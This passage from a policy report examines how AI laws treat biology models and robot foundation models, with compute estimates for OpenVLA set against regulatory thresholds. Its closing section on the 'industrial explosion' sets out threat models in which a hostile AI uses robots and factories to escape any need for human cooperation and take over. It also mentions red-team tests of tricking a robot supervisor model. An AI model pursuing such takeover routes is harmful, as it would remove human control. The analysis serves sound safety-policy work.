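Existing laws mostly don't cover biology models, which are far below the Californian and New York training-compute thresholds and produce none of the outputs in the EU's test for general-purpose models. Halstead thinks biological tools are unlikely to count as high-risk in the EU either, because the relevant list is based on intended use and no legitimate developer intends to build a weapon.

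Proposals to stop superintelligence could also miss biology models, understandably, because a DNA model doesn't pose the takeover risk they are meant to prevent. Under Aguirre's tiers, AlphaFold would need no approval before training, though regulators could demand a safety case before its release. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop the largest versions of ESM3 and Evo 2, but its draft treaty names medical uses as a possible reason for an exemption, and a developer could truthfully describe either model as medical research. A narrow tool might do the most harm in medicine, the field that also provides the strongest case for narrow AI.

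A system that does only a few things can still do a lot of damage, so lawmakers have to consider both range and harm when writing an exemption. A law could exempt narrow systems except those that design or modify biological agents, and set a separate test for the exceptions. The fenced welding arm and the driverless taxi would remain exempt, but a model for designing bacteriophages would not, although its developers might qualify for light regulation by showing that it performs badly on viruses that infect people. Someone would have to keep the list of exceptions up to date, and would need to know enough biology to avoid covering every laboratory that studies proteins.

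## Robots that run on general-purpose models

A biology model like Evo 2 may be dangerous despite its narrow subject. Many new robots, by contrast, run on software that starts as a general-purpose model, trained on text and pictures from the internet, and is then used to control movements such as those of a gripper. A law would group such a robot with ChatGPT if it classifies AI by origin, or with a welding arm if it classifies AI by function.

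### From pictures and words to movements

A robot foundation model is a large model trained to control many robots or do many tasks. Most are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and produce movements. Robot data is scarce, so developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In 2024 the largest collections of these recordings held roughly a million demonstrations, while language models learn from trillions of words. A model that has already processed many pictures of mugs doesn't need a demonstration with every kind of mug.

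*OpenVLA* (2024) describes one such model in unusual detail, because its developers, mostly at American universities, published the model, the data and the code. Newer models are better, but few are as open. OpenVLA controls a robot arm in four steps:

1. Two vision encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into numbers, divide the camera image into small patches and describe each patch.
2. A small network converts those descriptions into the format that a language model uses for words. The picture and the written instruction now form a single sequence.
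3. Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, predicts what comes next in the sequence. In a chatbot that would be a word. Here it is seven tokens that stand for a movement: three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it.
4. The robot's software converts the tokens back into numbers and moves the arm. The camera then takes another picture and the cycle starts again, about six times a second on a graphics card made for gaming.

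A language model has a fixed vocabulary, but an arm can move by any distance, so the developers had to turn distances into tokens. They divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin one of the 256 tokens that Llama 2 used least. If the gripper can shift up to 5 centimetres left or right in one step, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide, and a shift of 2 centimetres to the right is bin 179.

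The training works the same way as a language model's. OpenVLA's developers showed the model moments from 970,000 recorded demonstrations, had it predict the robot's next movement, and adjusted it whenever its prediction differed from the recording. They went through the recordings 27 times, whereas developers of language models usually go through their text once or twice.

Many newer models produce movements differently. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the American company Physical Intelligence. The company attached a movement network with 860 million parameters to Gemma 3, a small open model from Google with 4 billion parameters. The movement network starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a smooth sequence of 50 movements, enough for one second on most of the company's robots.

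Models that control robots are good at single steps but poor at long jobs, so developers often add a planning model. It breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door" and passes them one at a time to the model that moves the arms. The planner can be much larger than the movement model and come from a different company, so a rule on frontier AI might cover only one of them.

### What the newest models can do

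Google DeepMind uses separate models for planning and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced three models in July. Gemini Robotics 2 moves the robot, Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans and talks to people, and On-Device 2 moves robots that have no internet connection. According to *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the planner is adapted from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The company built the on-device model from its small Gemma models (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

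In November the company announced an improved movement model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) describes a trial on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

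The table adds results for Gemini Robotics 2 from The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* and Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. All the figures originally come from the companies.

| Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Arranging car parts in two factories | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
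| Gemini Robotics 2 | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| On-Device 2 | Tasks on two robots that were new to it, after brief extra training | Up to 53.3% and 75.6% |
| π0.7 | Tasks in its training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or familiar tasks on a new robot | 60% to 80% |

The factory result is impressive, but 96% is not enough for many jobs. If it means that 96% of the brackets ended up in the right place, a robot that handles 500 in a shift misplaces 20. Errors also accumulate across steps, so a ten-step chore with a 96% chance of success at each step would go right only 66% of the time (0.96^10) unless the robot noticed and fixed its mistakes. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last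 4% to be difficult.

π0.7's most interesting result is on shirts. Physical Intelligence had taught a small two-armed robot to fold them, then ran the model on a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms for which it had no laundry data at all. The model folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, steering the same arms remotely and also folding shirts with them for the first time, managed 80.6%. This is good evidence that a skill can move from one robot to another. It doesn't show that the robot folds as well as a person using their own hands, because remote control makes people clumsy.

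The same model was less successful when told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It made a few false starts and didn't finish, though it did much better when somebody talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the team then searched the training data for air fryers. They found two of their own recordings, in which a robot only closed one, and a few from an outside collection. They think the model probably learned the rest from pictures and text on the web. If so, the robot's abilities depend partly on the general-purpose base, and a robot maker couldn't simply leave it out.

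NVIDIA is more open with GR00T, a series of humanoid models that other companies can download and adapt. It trained the first version on videos of people, recordings of real and simulated robots, and synthetic data. That version beat rival models in simulation and controlled two kinds of humanoid in two-handed household tasks. A later version, N1.7, allows commercial use, and NVIDIA has said that its successor, N2, will more than double the success rate of leading models. In June, NVIDIA (2026) also announced a standard humanoid for university laboratories, with a body from the Chinese company Unitree. Eight weeks later the United States barred new foreign-made mobile robots, so laboratories may have trouble buying the next version of that body long before any law restricts the model that controls it.

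Figure, an American maker of humanoids, calls its model Helix. Figure's *Helix* describes the original version, which controlled only the upper body. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the new version controls the whole robot, which unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes without help. This single run doesn't establish how often the robot succeeds. In an unedited hour-long video, a Figure humanoid sorted packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, and the company has claimed 95% accuracy for that task.

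That figure comes from *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026). They found in February that most jobs that require robots to handle objects were still in the laboratory. The main exceptions were simple jobs, such as picking items in warehouses, where purpose-built systems already worked well. Roboticists told them that reliability there is above 99%. The Mercedes trial is encouraging but still falls short of the reliability warehouses expect.

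### The training compute behind OpenVLA

OpenVLA's developers published enough to show how a real robot model would fare under the thresholds in earlier sections. Meta trained the base language model on about 2 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 2,000,000,000,000 = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

For the robot training, the developers ran 64 A100 chips for 14 days, or about 21,500 chip-hours. At 312 trillion operations per second, and assuming that the chips achieved 40% of their top speed, that comes to

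21,500 × 3,600 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP

The total is about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The table compares it with the main thresholds.

| Rule | What counts | OpenVLA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty, if Llama 2 predates it | Robot training | 9.7 × 10^21 FLOP | Just below 10^22, so no permission needed |
| MIRI's treaty, if the whole model is new | Base and robot training | 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP | Between 10^22 and 10^24, so inspectors must approve |
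| EU indicator for general-purpose models | Base and robot training | 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP | Just below 10^23 |
| EU rule on modified models | Robot training as a share of the base | About 12% | Below one third |
| California and New York | Base and robot training | 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP | About a thousandth of 10^26 |

Two of these results are uncomfortably close to a threshold. If the chips had run at 42% of their top speed instead of 40%, the robot training would have passed 10^22 FLOP and needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors under the treaty. Nobody outside the project knows the true percentage. A regulator could ask for exact records, but the developers would have to know how efficiently their chips would run before they started training.

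The EU total depends on what one leaves out. It excludes failed experiments, which is normal, and a short round of training that joined the vision encoders to the language model. It also excludes the training of the encoders themselves. They have about 600 million parameters between them, so if each had learned from some 1.8 trillion image patches, they would have added

6 × 600,000,000 × 1,800,000,000,000 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

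which is enough to push the total just over 10^23. *OpenVLA* suggests that the three components learned from trillions of tokens, so this is possible. Even then OpenVLA wouldn't meet the EU's indicator, because it generates only movements.

The one-third rule is much easier to apply. Even if the chips had run at full speed, which never happens, the robot training would have used 29% as much compute as training the base model.

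### If the base is a frontier model

Suppose a robot maker did the same training on a frontier model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Models of that size are no longer rare. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and expected about 30 by the start of 2027.

Training the robot would now take about 0.005% of the base model's compute, far below the EU's one-third limit. The AI company would exceed the compute thresholds in the EU, California and New York. The FRONTIER Act's unclear wording or Aguirre's counting rule could still cover the robot maker.

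MIRI's treaty would push robot makers towards the largest existing models, which seems backwards. If a frontier model predated the treaty, a robot maker could fine-tune it without approval, because the robot training would still be below 10^22 FLOP. But training a small new model from scratch, with 1 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP and therefore require the approval of two governments. MIRI could reply that the large models already exist and that the aim is to stop new ones.

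A large base model matters for safety only if the robot retains the model's other abilities. On-Device 2 can output only movements, which Google DeepMind says limits the usual risks of harmful text. Someone might be able to retrain a movement model to produce language again, but with OpenVLA there would be no point, because anyone can download its base model, Llama 2. If a company sold household robots containing a secret frontier model, however, every customer would own a copy that a thief could try to extract. AI companies have good reason to keep such models on their own servers, and most would be too big for a robot anyway, given that OpenVLA already needs 15 gigabytes of memory.

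The planner is a more serious concern. ER 2 accepts text, images, video and sound, and can write up to 64,000 tokens at a time. It can also search the web and call other software. If a household humanoid gets its plans from a model like that, its movement model could still cause injuries such as crushed fingers, but the planner raises much the same questions as any other AI agent.

### Robots that need a frontier model while they work

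The phrase "robots depend on frontier AI" can refer to robots that contact a frontier model while they work, robots whose makers trained them once from an older open model, or robots whose engineers used frontier AI to build them. A freeze on frontier training would affect each kind differently. A freeze here means a rule like MIRI's that stops the development of stronger general models but lets people keep using existing ones.

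A robot that gets its instructions from a frontier model over the internet would keep working throughout a freeze. Its owner would lose only future improvements to the model that plans its work. Rivière and Denain report, for example, that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to work out what needs doing, and that Musk has described xAI's Grok as the future coordinator for Tesla's Optimus humanoids.

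The improvements could include safety. Google used a newer general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, to supervise its robots' decisions, and tested whether people could trick it into approving dangerous actions. UA.News reports that it responded safely to 98.8% of the prompts, compared with 73.5% for ER 2, while Infobae reports 99.5% and 82%. Either way, the newer model let through far fewer dangerous requests. A freeze a year earlier might have prevented that gain. But Google hasn't shown that the gain required a stronger model, and training an older one on similar tricks might have helped nearly as much.

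Withdrawing a model, for instance through a suspension under the FRONTIER Act, would be much worse for these robots than a freeze. Robot makers should probably have a second planner in reserve whatever Congress does, since servers and internet connections also fail.

A robot can rely on a model in the cloud without needing a frontier model. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs in the cloud, and Physical Intelligence began offering its own models that way in October, though its π0.7 has only about 5 billion parameters. A rule that treated every cloud-connected robot as a user of frontier AI would cover many whose models could run on a good graphics card.

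### Robots trained once from an open model

A freeze would do the least immediate damage to robots built from small open models, and this is a large group. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), which surveys the base models that robot developers choose, finds that most have between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The biggest of these are still tiny by frontier standards. To use 10^26 FLOP, a developer would have to train a 4-billion-parameter model on

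10^26 ÷ (6 × 4,000,000,000) ≈ 4.2 × 10^15 tokens

or roughly 2,000 times as much text as Llama 2 had. Even MIRI's far lower cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow 42 trillion tokens, though inspectors would have to approve the run. A freeze at the frontier could therefore leave plenty of room for new base models of the size that robots use.

There is also decent evidence that robot makers can improve their robots without larger base models. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed the earlier 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. Ai and colleagues tested how much their data mattered by removing a fifth of it. The model still did fairly well on unfamiliar tasks when they removed a random fifth, but much worse when they removed the fifth with the greatest variety of tasks. More varied recordings seem to help a great deal, and limits on frontier training would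 not stop companies from collecting them.

A robot's performance still depends on which base model it uses. OpenVLA's developers tried three and found that the best beat the runner-up by about 10 percentage points, which they attributed to better vision encoders. A robot maker could avoid language models by using something like Octo, a controller with 93 million parameters that *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes as purpose-built. But OpenVLA clearly outperformed Octo after fine-tuning. The Toyota Research Institute also compared a broadly pretrained model with single-task specialists across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, and the pretrained model matched or beat the specialists on nearly every task. An exemption that covered only purpose-built robots would therefore exclude the more promising technology.

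A freeze could hold robots back more over a decade, because developers often improve small models by distilling large ones and would eventually have no new large models to distill. Robots that can work offline on a small model may also be safer with online access to a larger one. Google DeepMind recommends pairing On-Device 2 with a reasoning model that can judge whether an instruction is dangerous, along with ordinary controls on force and collisions.

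Factories could cope with a freeze on advanced AI better than households. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, says developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks. A car plant can choose accuracy because its managers decide where the bins go. A household robot has to handle new pans, a different duvet and a chair in the wrong place. If a freeze slowed progress towards robots with that range of abilities, buyers of household humanoids would wait longest, while warehouses that already use purpose-built systems would be barely affected.

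### Engineers who use frontier AI

Frontier models also help engineers build robots that never connect to such a model themselves. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes how DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to train Gemini Robotics 2.5. Engineers filmed a real scene, then Argon built a detailed simulation of it and ran thousands of practice attempts. Argon also helped them work out from video why a robot had failed. Infobae reports that robots learned new tasks in weeks instead of months.

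Simulated practice is valuable because a real robot can break things and needs someone to put the objects back after each try. NVIDIA markets this approach more widely and has released GR00T-Dreams, a tool that generates synthetic movement data for humanoids (NVIDIA, 2025). Much of this work depends more on good simulation software than on the strongest general model, though a strong model can write that software.

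Under a freeze, engineers would keep their existing tools, and their finished robots wouldn't change. They would lose whatever speed a better assistant might have added, which is hard to estimate. Google reports that version 2.5 succeeds 30% to 100% more often than its predecessor, depending on the task, but the new version also learned from 5,000 hours of recordings with touch sensors, and nobody has published a comparison with and without Argon. My guess is that this loss would start small and become the largest of the three after several years, because a model that can do most of an engineer's job would speed up everything else in robotics.

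People who worry about superintelligence would also be most reluctant to make an exception at that point, because a model strong enough to take over robotics engineering could probably take over much AI research as well. Amodei's waiting period would separate the two uses, but a freeze on training can't, because the same training run produces both abilities.

### The industrial explosion

Some researchers worry that large numbers of robots would make advanced AI more dangerous. An AI system that exists only on servers needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair cooling pumps. If robots could do all of that, a hostile system would no longer need human cooperation.

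*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note for the research group Forethought, sets out the best-known version of this argument. Davidson and Hadshar argue that once AI can do human mental work, physical production could also grow explosively, in three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers and make them more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and automated factories build robots that build more factories. Finally, nanotechnology replaces ordinary machinery. They think the amount of physical labour could eventually double within days.

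The important quantity is the doubling time, which is how long robots and their factories would take to double their own numbers. If it were one year, a million robots would become about a billion in ten years, since 2^10 is 1,024, and if it were one month, that growth would take ten months. Humanoid production can grow quickly today because it starts from almost nothing and people supply the labour, so current growth rates are weak evidence of this doubling time.

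Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. *The industrial explosion* gives two reasons. AI chips double in performance for their price about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency at least once a year, whereas robot technology may take one to four years. Building a robot factory also takes longer than training a model, so each round of growth is slower. But the two explosions could reinforce each other, because robots could build power plants and chip factories, which would supply more compute for AI. Forethought adds that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner.

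This argument is awkward for someone who wants to restrict frontier AI and promote robots. If the restrictions failed after twenty years of mass automation, the machines would already be there for a superintelligence to use. Limits on robots would be a second safeguard. They would also give people more time to notice that something was wrong, because robots and factories are harder to hide than software.

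One objection to restricting robots is that the explosion begins only after AI has automated mental work. If a ban on superintelligence holds, nothing drives the later stages, and robots remain ordinary machines. If the ban fails, limiting robots may not help much, because the first stage uses human workers, and a system that can persuade or pay people to build its factories doesn't need humanoids to start. I think this objection is fairly strong against restricting robots instead of frontier AI, but weaker against restricting both.

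Today's robots are also a long way from running factories alone. Rivière and Denain found that they usually work three to ten times more slowly than people and seldom cope with new settings, though they can make up some of the time by working 20 hours a day. One humanoid fails to seal a plastic bag 60% of the time, and robots with such limits won't be building their successors soon. This is reassuring about the next few years, but much less so about robots that a superintelligence might design, the case Davidson and Hadshar have in mind.

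It is unclear how likely any of this is. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who has written a series on the subject. The person who posted the interview to a discussion forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The same criticism applies to much of this literature. If a paper shows that robots could double every month under favourable assumptions, a government still needs to know how probable those assumptions are.

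A country that held back its own robots for safety might leave the industrial advantage to a rival. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. China already installs more than half of the world's new factory robots.

Existing restrictions on robots are a poor defence against this danger. The American import ban exempts the fixed industrial robots that would do much of the work in a factory that makes other robots, and it does not limit how many robots American manufacturers can build. Regulators trying to address an industrial explosion would have to consider how much of a supply chain, from the power station to the finished robot, could keep running without people.
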